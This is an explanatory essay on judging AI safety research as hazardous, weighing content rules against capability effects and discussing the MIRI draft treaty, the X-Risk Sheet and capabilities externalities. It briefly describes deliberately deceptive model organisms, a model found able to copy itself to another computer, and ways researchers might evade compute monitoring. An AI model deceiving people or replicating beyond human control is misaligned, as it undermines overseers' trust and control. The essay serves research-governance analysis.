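# When AI safety research counts as hazardous: judging it by its content or by its effect on capabilities

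## Two ways to judge research dangerous

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for making models do what people intend, and interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Some of this work may create dangers of its own. A safety team may build a harmful system to study it, or publish a technique that other developers use to build more powerful models sooner. Researchers and funders who worry about this can judge whether a project is hazardous by looking at what the research contains or by estimating how much it speeds up the development of AI.

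The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose one team trains a small language model to lie about certain topics. Because the team planted the fault, it knows which answers are lies and can count how many a lie detector catches. (Researchers call a deliberately faulty model like this a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.) Another team works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, and finds a way to get better results from the same number of human ratings.

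Someone who objects to building deceptive machines will stop the lying model and allow the work on learning people's preferences, because nothing in its description sounds harmful. Someone who worries about the pace of AI development will probably do the reverse. The lying model is weaker than products already on sale, and knowing how to make a model lie about chosen topics does little to help a company build a better one, whereas a better way to learn what people want is useful to every company that sells a chatbot.

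### The two criteria

A *content principle* is a rule for judging research by what it studies, does or produces, without forecasting what others will do with it. "Do not train a model to deceive people" is a content principle. A reviewer needs only a description of the project to apply it. The wording may still raise hard questions, such as whether a model that bluffs at poker is deceiving anyone, but the answers depend only on the project.

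A *capability effect* is the difference that a piece of research makes to how soon or how widely more capable AI exists, compared with the world in which the researchers did not do the work or did not share it. On this criterion, research is hazardous when the effect is large. A reviewer has to estimate two things: what others will do with the result, and what they would have done without it. Suppose that a paper lets developers build a certain kind of model in January, and that they would have found the method by themselves in March. The effect on timing is

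(date without the research) − (date with the research) = two months,

however important the method may be. If a rival laboratory was about to publish the same method a week later, the effect shrinks to a week. Once the paper is out, nobody can observe the date without it. The word "widely" calls for a separate comparison, since a method may leave the date of the first such model unchanged and still let twenty more companies build one.

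The same comparison appears in discussions of model releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

"More capable" also needs a definition. The report's glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. By that definition, skill at lying is a capability, and the lying model has gained one. People who worry about the pace of AI usually mean *general capabilities*, a model's competence across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and answering questions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, ties the term to accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. It specifies typical tasks because of a mathematical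 result called the no free lunch theorem. No learning method beats all others on every possible problem, so competence can be general only across the kinds of task that people actually set.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work on a safety goal. The externality is a property of a method, and researchers can look for it by testing a model with and without that method. The capability effect, by contrast, is a change in the world, so a method could raise a model's scores considerably and have almost no capability effect if every developer already has something equally good.

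Writers sometimes begin with one criterion and finish with the other. *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (NicholasKross, 2023) begins with a test of effects, counting interpretability work as dangerous when it raises an AI system's capabilities without making the system more aligned with human goals. The essay then offers rules of thumb. Under one of them, a project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change that thinking. A reader can apply this rule from the project's description alone, but the rule is a shortcut for estimating effects, so it is only as reliable as a project's content is at predicting its effects.

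### What counts as safety research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, and they compare three accounts. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering that uses the discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing their likelihood.

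The choice of conception determines which subjects count as safety research. Work on algorithmic bias counts under the Safety Conception but is marginal at best under the Catastrophic Conception. A philosophical argument that advanced AI agents would seek power counts under both, but the Engineering Conception excludes it because it uses no engineering method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception. They argue that it explains what the field's very different projects have in common, and that using it to set research priorities and policy would reduce more harm.

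Recent surveys also define the field broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed papers, found research on a wide range of risks and disputes the idea that AI safety is chiefly about existential ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its priorities range from filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data to evaluating models that may hide their misalignment from testers.

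The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses a narrower definition. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers research that could help to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Work that increases the general competence of AI systems, such as improving generative modelling, qualifies only when researchers carry it out as part of a coherent plan to minimise existential risk. The same experiment could therefore count as existential safety research at one laboratory but not at another.

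We can therefore learn little about a project's danger from the label "safety research". The Safety Conception sorts projects by their aim, and for the Future of Life Institute some cases depend on the researchers' plan. Judging research by its content or by its effect on capabilities leaves out the aim. The team with the lying model and the team working on preferences may both want to reduce harm, so a funder that exempted safety research from review would exempt both.

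### Hazard, overall harm and the decision that follows

To call research hazardous is to say less than that it does harm overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and they break down the risk from any given hazard as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign merely indicates that the parts interact. Their illustration is a chemical plant. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). The lying model fits the same scheme. Its trained habit of deception is the hazard, but if it runs on an isolated machine and nobody relies on its answers, exposure is close to nil.

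The equation leaves out benefits, so even a substantial risk may be worth taking. The philosopher Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that a development can carry a risk and still be good on balance and worth pursuing vigorously. Papers that warn about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend, draw the same distinction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour in fine detail may make catastrophic misuse more likely. It treats the size of that danger as an empirical question and does not consider the danger enough reason by itself to give up on alignment. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but rejects a halt to the research on the grounds that badly aligned models already hurt people, including in reported cases of suicide, and that the stakes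 rise as systems act with less human oversight.

A reviewer who has classified a project as hazardous still has to decide what to do about it. The researchers could decline to do the work, do it without publishing it, or share it only with people they have vetted. A funder could decline to pay for it. These measures deal with different dangers. Withholding a paper does not stop a harmful model from leaking out of the laboratory, and it may do little about the capability effect if the company that made the discovery builds it into its own products. Refusing a grant does not prevent the work if another funder pays for it.

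Bostrom adds the option of not responding at all, which he thinks is often best because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He also notes that policies restricting information have historically often served special interests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises a similar worry, that researchers could use talk of dangerous information as a pretext for selective secrecy. It proposes that each decision to withhold something go to a review committee that includes the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Some claims would require a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve research on human subjects. The aim is a documented decision that others can contest. Such a committee could use either criterion.

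### Dual use and information hazards

Arguments about hazardous research often depend on the meaning of "dual use", which broadly means usable for both good and harmful ends. People use the phrase in three senses, and a project can be dual use in one sense but not another.

The oldest sense of "dual-use" concerns a technology taken by itself. Nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs, and anyone can see this without knowing who else is working on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term this way, defining dual-use science as research with beneficial applications, such as in healthcare or energy, that people could also misuse to cause harm. In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that machine-learning methods from drug discovery have also advanced the design of chemical weapons.

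Among alignment researchers, the phrase often describes work that advances both alignment and capabilities. Such work can advance capabilities without anyone misusing it. For example, training a model on people's preferences over ordinary tasks may make it more intelligent in general because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika remark, users prefer smarter models.

In the remaining sense, a discovery is dual use when it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. For example, an alignment researcher may need robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual inputs, as one component of a larger plan for safe AI. A developer with no interest in that plan may use the same result to make systems perform well in new domains. Whether this brings a bad technology closer depends on what other people are researching and how near they are to succeeding, so the answer can change from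 year to year.

Applying these senses of "dual use" takes different amounts of knowledge. A description of a technology is often enough to show that it has a harmful use. Finding out whether a method advances both alignment and capabilities means testing it. Judging whether it is a prerequisite for dangerous later technologies requires forecasting the whole field. The lying model is dual use mainly in the oldest sense, since a fraudster might adapt the recipe for making it. Better preference learning is the standard example of work that advances both alignment and capabilities.

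Bostrom's term *information hazard* overlaps with both ways of judging research. He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without any details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that others will try to build one and succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something that is already public. This last form matters when estimating a paper's effect on capabilities, because a new paper may have an effect even if the method it discusses is already in print.

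The worry about preference learning is closest to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge increases technological, organisational or economic capabilities that then have bad consequences. His main example is the quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. A reviewer checking those early papers for objectionable content would have found none, whereas a pathogen's genome is immediately recognisable as dangerous. Some hazards of research involve no dangerous information. If the lying model ended up in a product by mistake and misled customers, the model's behaviour would cause the harm, regardless of what anyone learned from the study.

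### The possible verdicts

Each of the two criteria can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible verdicts. For the content criterion, the table uses a rule against creating or strengthening dangerous behaviour in a model.

Two of its examples are new. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, says some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is in competitors' mutual interest. It adds that sharing may be a delicate matter when a technique goes beyond testing and draws out abilities that are more dangerous. The other new example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs or behaviour that are unusual for a system. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that researchers can improve it without substantial gains in general capabilities.

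| | Small capability effect | Large capability effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Content principle rules it out** | Training a small model to deceive in order to test lie detectors | Developing methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system |
| **Content principle allows it** | Improving anomaly detection while general accuracy stays the same | Improving how models learn from human preferences |

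The entry for drawing out dangerous capabilities is based on the assumption that other developers could use the same methods to get more capability out of their own models. A technique that worked on only one laboratory's system would belong in the left-hand column.

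## Principles about content

A content principle can forbid a topic, a method, an artefact or a piece of information, and the choice determines when a project has to stop. A ban on a topic stops the project before it begins, while a ban on a method stops it when it reaches an experiment that uses the method. A ban on an artefact limits what researchers may build. A ban on information lets them find out anything but prevents them from sharing what the ban covers.

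### Four kinds of rule

"Do no research on distributed training" is a rule about a topic. Distributed training means training one model on computers at separate sites. It makes AI development harder for governments to monitor, because many small sites are harder to find than one large data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a paper in May 2026 on whether distributed training would undermine limits on computing power, according to its *Research* page. The rule would forbid this paper even though MIRI supports such limits. A rule-maker could exempt policy analysis, but an analysis good enough to warn inspectors may also show a developer how to evade them.

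A rule about a method forbids a procedure, whatever the subject. Biology's lists of experiments of concern work this way, as would a rule against training on a model's internals. A rule against rewarding a model in training for statements that its trainers know to be false would probably stop the team with the lying model. It would also stop a games studio from training a character in a detective story to deny the murder. But a company could still train a chatbot on the ratings of people who, through ignorance, prefer confident wrong answers, because these trainers do not know that the answers are false. That chatbot might mislead far more people than the game character.

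One possible rule about artefacts is "Do not produce a model that can copy itself to another computer and keep running there without human help." Suppose a team tests an existing model by connecting it to software that can run commands, and finds that it can now copy itself. The team has not changed the model, so whether the team has broken the rule depends on whether "model" includes the attached software. The team also could not have known before the test that the model would be able to copy itself. Rules about artefacts often have this weakness, since people may discover only afterwards that they have broken them.

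Rules about information have the longest history. A seemingly precise rule such as "Do not publish instructions for building a nuclear weapon" would not have covered one of the most important secrets of the Second World War, a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law would treat restrictions on AI, recount that physicists outside Germany chose not to publish it. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

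The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much broader. By default, it classified all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The Act would probably have covered the carbon measurement, but it also covered civilian power stations, and Congress had to loosen it in 1954 so that a nuclear industry could exist.

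### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest attempt to write such rules for AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, but acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

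The draft limits the computing power that developers may spend on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would need none. (For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the ceiling on further training is 10²³.)

Scher and colleagues add rules on research because better algorithms would erode these limits. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of size C carried out t years from now would achieve what today takes

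C × 3ᵗ.

Since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100, a run of just under 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now would match a present-day run of nearly 10²⁴. If nobody had lowered the thresholds by then, no inspector would have looked at it.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. It lists:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed;
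- distributed training methods that would let developers build ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

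The Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative, sorts the research on the list into Controlled and Banned. Researchers may continue Controlled Research while their government monitors it and opens it to the division for review. Nobody may carry out Banned Research, and no state may assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The clause on assistance is deliberately broad so that if a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, each state is responsible for its part.

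Article VIII contains no test for deciding whether restricted work is Controlled or Banned. The division draws the boundary, answers researchers' questions about it and can move it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the boundary immediately for thirty days. After that, the change needs approval from an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

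The draft allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on its AI Technique Whitelist. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must check the code and approve the run in writing before it starts. If they find a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) that is not on the list, the run cannot go ahead, and they do not have to work out whether the optimiser is dangerous. An unlisted technique may also be evidence that someone has been doing restricted research.

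Early experiments, however, can be too small for the whitelist to cover. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up on how governments could enforce such rules, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which is a tenth of the whitelist's threshold. A researcher could therefore discover a method unobserved, and inspectors would catch it only when somebody tried to use it on a large monitored cluster. Scher still considers monitoring these clusters especially valuable, because a secret project would most want to use the largest ones.

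Under Article IX, each state would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas, penalises violations and provides a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. International measures could include interviews, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations and monitoring of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

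### Safety research under the draft

Article VIII doesn't exempt safety research from its tests. The lying model would pass because it is small enough to train without approval and does little to advance capabilities. A better way of learning from human ratings might fail because it is a method of training general-purpose AI and could increase capabilities significantly. A reviewer who worries about the pace of AI would come to the same conclusions about these two projects.

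Under the separate article on training, the technical body may authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training runs above the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the treaty, describes these as specialised runs for purposes such as "narrow safety". A team that needs a large model for an evaluation could apply under this clause. It is much less useful to a team whose new alignment technique also makes models more capable, because the obstacle is the technique itself, not the size of the run.

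This gap matters for the treaty's own purpose. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is that the alignment field has a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Some of the work that would build that record might be restricted research.

### How the wording changed

An earlier version of the treaty appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The site's drafts of *Article VIII* and *Article IX* are stricter than the November paper in several places.

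| Subject | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of training frontier models | Restricts any improvement in capabilities or in the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use | Restricts significant gains towards superintelligence and dramatic savings in computing power |
| Distributed training | Restricts all methods, along with training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricts methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities or evade the limits |
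| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research | Restricts research that would materially advance towards ASI |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities |
| Chip design and manufacture | Restricts advances | Restricts advances |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

Suppose an engineer wants to improve a railway timetabling program that follows hand-written rules and learns nothing from data. If the program counts as AI, the website draft restricts her work because it covers every approach beyond machine learning, while the paper allows her to continue. The change spares much harmless research, but it also makes the article harder to apply. Under the website draft, a reviewer could train a model with and without a new method and see whether the method improved it. Under the paper, the reviewer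 must also judge whether the improvement is "significant" and whether it leads "toward superintelligent performance". The limits on training are numerical, but there are no numerical thresholds for "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically".

The drafters have not settled these details. When a reader suggested alternative definitions online, someone replying for the team said they did not have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be. Scher's later study of enforcement leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit. As of September 2026, MIRI's list of publications included no paper devoted to the question.

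### Bans defined by outcome

The November paper ties restricted research to superintelligence, which exposes Article VIII to an objection that a lawyer raised two months earlier in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks, define what is banned as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer replies that a ban has to work before the harm occurs, and that a definition based only on the final outcome cannot be applied until it is too late.

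The post recommends banning measurable precursors instead. Nuclear agreements set thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a missile payload of 500 kg carried 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving systematically, but offers these only as illustrations. Violators should face strict liability, under which the authorities need not prove intent or carelessness. The definitions also have to be exact, because companies will exploit any vagueness. Multinationals already do this with tax law, legally paying far less than legislators intended, and the lawyer argues that society cannot risk an AGI ban that companies mostly avoid.

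*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the part about liability. It argues that strict liability would leave fatal gaps when applied to highly capable AI, and that the argument for it often rests on faulty analogies. It proposes turning good safety ideas into specific legal duties instead, which would still require exact rules.

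The MIRI draft follows the lawyer's advice on training. It sets computation thresholds, and anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to build ASI. On research it does the opposite and judges a project by its effect. The draft defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, so a project "materially advances toward ASI" if it brings that capability nearer. To ban a new algorithm under this test, an official would have to show how it could lead to a machine that does not yet exist.

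The lawyer's objection does not show that rules must ignore effects. Laws against drunk driving punish people for creating a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. They work because ample evidence shows how alcohol affects drivers, and because a breath test can settle whether someone is over the limit. A rule such as "Do not publish a technique that halves the computation needed to train a model to a given score" would also be exact and apply before any harm, while directly targeting progress in capabilities. The argument does show that a legal rule needs a test that someone can carry out in time.

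The lawyer's suggested precursors may not meet that requirement, because an ability to replicate can be observed only in a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities beforehand. The lawyer considers limits on computing power a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around. A legislator may have to choose between regulating by a proxy that can be measured before training and regulating by capabilities that can be measured only once the model exists.

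American courts would demand evidence of effects even for a rule written purely about content. Mark and Scher conclude that a government scheme to classify AI research would count as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing what was supposed to be the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger, even an existential one, would meet the standard without hard evidence.

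### The case for rules that need no forecast

Content rules have four advantages: researchers can know the rules in advance, outsiders can check compliance, the same rules apply to everyone, and nobody has to trust researchers' forecasts about their own work. Existing proposals achieve each of these only in part.

A researcher who can read the rule before starting a project can choose another project. This is fairer than condemning her afterwards for consequences she did not foresee. It also makes deterrence possible, because people know which work is illegal. Scher expects that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

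AI changes quickly, so a fixed list of forbidden work goes out of date. A note to the website draft points out that AlphaGo, the state of the art in 2016, does not fit neatly into today's sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference. A rule written around AlphaGo in 2016 might have missed the language models that followed. The MIRI draft lets officials change the categories, overnight if necessary. Each change makes the rule more accurate but harder for researchers to know in advance. Researchers may also discover something restricted by accident, which is why Article IX provides for such cases.

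Compliance with a rule is easier to check when the rule concerns something an inspector can see. Scher suggests that AI tools could read an organisation's code and report only that it contains, for example, a novel training algorithm, without revealing trade secrets to the inspectors. No such tool could determine from the code what competitors will do with the algorithm in two years.

The features of research that inspectors can see may not be the ones that matter. Inspectors cannot monitor every small group of chips, and a team can describe its work so that it counts as permitted. Under the MIRI draft, someone with a better general training method has a strong incentive to present it as research on drug discovery. One rough idea from the online discussion was to ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This would expose the false label, but only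 after someone had built the system and others had tried it elsewhere. Harmful work can also avoid a ban without being mislabelled. For example, a rule that forbids only dangerous behaviour would allow better preference learning.

A rule that forbids a procedure for everyone protects researchers from favouritism, because reviewers cannot approve a laboratory's work out of admiration for its founder or refuse it out of dislike. But a rule that ignores who is doing the work and why will also catch people it was not meant to catch. Mark and Scher describe the case of Bernstein, who developed an encryption algorithm as an academic project. US law treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, and Bernstein complained that he was not free to teach his algorithm or discuss it at conferences. A federal district court ruled in his favour in 1996, although its ruling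 does not bind other courts.

Exceptions can protect such people, but somebody has to grant them, which can let favouritism back in. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body exempt activities they consider safe, though either of two governments can veto the decision. Scher warns that the means of enforcing research restrictions could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work the rules were not meant to cover.

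The remaining advantage of principles about content is that they don't depend on researchers' own predictions. Scientists want their projects to go ahead, and their careers may depend on it, so they are poor judges of whether those projects are too dangerous. Even a disinterested scientist would struggle to judge this. Scher calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult" and cites this as an obstacle to having officials review research plans in advance.

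Critics can reply that a rule about content still depends on a forecast, made by whoever writes the rule instead of by the researcher. People propose bans on training models to deceive, for example, because they expect bad consequences. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues openly defend the research ban by predicting that algorithms will keep improving, that sudden breakthroughs will occur and that approaches other than deep learning may succeed with far fewer chips. If those predictions are wrong, the ban loses most of its justification. The forecast is less visible in a whitelist, because the inspector doesn't have to predict anything, but the officials who decided what to put on the list did.

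This objection is correct, but it leaves the case for rules partly standing. One forecast about a whole class of projects, made in public by people with no stake in any of them, may be more reliable than a hundred private forecasts by interested parties. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how much the projects in the class differ. Suppose that a rule covers 100 projects, of which 10 would do harm H each and the other 90 would each produce a benefit B. Suppose also that researchers judging their own work would approve all the beneficial projects and half of the harmful ones. The ban prevents five more harmful projects than self-assessment does, and it costs 90 beneficial ones. It is the better policy only if

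5H > 90B, or H > 18B.

A crude rule is well worth having if a harmful project might help cause a catastrophe, because H could then easily be thousands of times B. The rule is probably a mistake if a typical harmful project only brings the next generation of chatbots forward by a week. People who disagree about content rules often disagree about the size of H, which arguing over the rule's wording will not settle.

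### Whether research can be wrong whatever its results

The arguments so far justify content rules as a way to avoid bad consequences. A rule could also have a moral basis that does not depend on consequences. Scher and colleagues do not claim such a basis for their treaty. They call their case for banning research "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one", meaning that nobody can prevent ASI without stopping the research that leads to it.

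Research on human beings provides the clearest examples of work that is wrong regardless of what it discovers. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what disease they had, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. Even if the study had led to a cure, the researchers would have wronged those men by deceiving them and withholding treatment. The objection is to how the researchers treated the men, and syphilis remains a legitimate subject of research.

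Some AI safety experiments could be wrong for the same reason. If a team released its lying model to the public to see how many people believed it, the team would be deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. That would be wrong even if the results led to an excellent lie detector. If the model stays on an isolated machine and everyone who reads its answers knows it lies, nobody is deceived. Someone who still thinks the work is wrong in itself needs another reason, perhaps that it is wrong to make something designed to deceive, even for study. But then it would also be wrong for a security engineer to write a fake phishing email to train her colleagues, and few people would accept that.

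A more promising principle is that it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd and hits nobody has still done wrong, and so would a laboratory that took a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, even if everything turned out well. The drafters suggest that states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to people who deliberately pursue ASI at humanity's expense, which seems to draw on this principle. A reviewer applying it would still need a forecast to judge how dangerous the research was when the laboratory began it.

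## Capability effects and how to measure them

Researchers cannot observe a capability effect directly, so they usually start by testing how much a method improves the model they apply it to. They then have to judge who else will use the method, how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of it, and how much harm the lost time will do.

### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain capabilities externalities with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its score on a safety metric, such as how reliably it detects unusual inputs. She might produce model B, which has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities, or model C, which has a better safety score than A but is also more capable in general. Model C's extra general capability is the externality.

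Hendrycks and Mazeika consider model B the clearer improvement because greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it. They note that people, too, can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

Safety and capability often rise together. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses general data, makes a model more accurate and better at handling unusual inputs. An agent that understands its surroundings better can do more and is less likely to cause unwanted side effects. Work aimed at safety can also improve both. For example, making a model more truthful may mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Ordinary AI research already aims for greater accuracy, so Hendrycks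 and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

To find out whether they have produced a model like B or one like C, researchers need to measure the method's effect on both the safety metric and a proxy for general capabilities. The proxy could be accuracy on a benchmark such as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or an agent's score in Atari video games.

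Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of ImageNet models against their skill at detecting anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better, so building a more accurate classifier will probably improve anomaly detection as a by-product. But researchers can also improve anomaly detection without substantially improving accuracy. A safety method therefore has to do better than the trend among ordinary models predicts, because general progress would have brought the predicted improvement anyway.

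### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the balance between safety and capabilities or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. They give no formula for it. The obvious one is

ratio = safety score ÷ capability score.

The scores below are invented. Model D is an addition to their three, with a smaller externality than model C.

| Model | Safety score | Capability score | Ratio |
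|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.100 |
| B | 12 | 100 | 0.120 |
| C | 12 | 120 | 0.100 |
| D | 12 | 110 | 0.109 |

Model D has a better ratio than model A, but it may still be more dangerous. Suppose that each point of capability lets a model do one unit of damage and each point of safety prevents one unit. Model A can then do 90 units of damage and model D 98. If the chance of a disaster instead depended on the ratio, model D would be safer. Someone who knows only the ratio cannot tell which assumption is true.

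The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Benchmark scores, like Celsius temperatures, have no natural zero, and 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If the designers of the safety test had added 100 points to every score, model A's ratio would be 110 ÷ 100 = 1.10 and model D's would be 112 ÷ 110 = 1.02. The ratio would now fall from model A to model D, although neither model has changed.

Comparing a model with the trend gives a result that doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set. If ordinary models gain one point of safety for every ten points of capability, an ordinary model with a capability score of 110 would have a safety score of 11. Model D has the same capability score but a safety score of 12, one point above the trend. This shows that its makers did something for safety beyond making it more capable, but not that the world is better off with model D than with model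 A.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer more cautious researchers a stricter rule of avoiding capabilities externalities altogether. Model B satisfies it and model D does not. The rule removes the need to weigh safety gains against capability gains, but it also rejects methods whose safety gains would have justified their capability gains.

Some researchers say that they must advance capabilities to study the problems of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply better models. The second answer depends on whether others would have done the work anyway. Other researchers say that a team with good motives should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and they suspect that the team would reduce risk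 more by spending the money on safety.

The remaining objection is that safety work may create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that the field should guard against this. Even model B could therefore have a capability effect. A company might hold back a powerful model because it cannot tell when the model behaves strangely. A better anomaly detector would let the company release the model sooner, even though the detector adds nothing to the model's capabilities.

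### The X-Risk Sheet

The appendix to Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper contains a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can fill in for their own work. Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

- Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.
- Question 10 asks for one way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risks. Its purpose is to make researchers look for weaknesses in their own case.
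- Question 11 asks whether the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- Question 12 asks whether it helps research towards any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.
- Question 13 asks whether general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts how well people perform the task. If so, a model that improves at it may be improving in general.
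- Question 14, which resembles a funding rule of the US National Science Foundation, asks whether the work advances safety along with other capabilities or as a consequence of advancing them.

No single answer is decisive. Researchers can answer questions 11 to 13 from a description of the project and some general knowledge, so these questions use a project's content as evidence of its effects. They give the expected results for the report's two opening examples. A team that improves learning from human preferences would have to answer yes to question 12, because helpfulness is on the list. A team that trains a small model to lie could probably answer no to all three.

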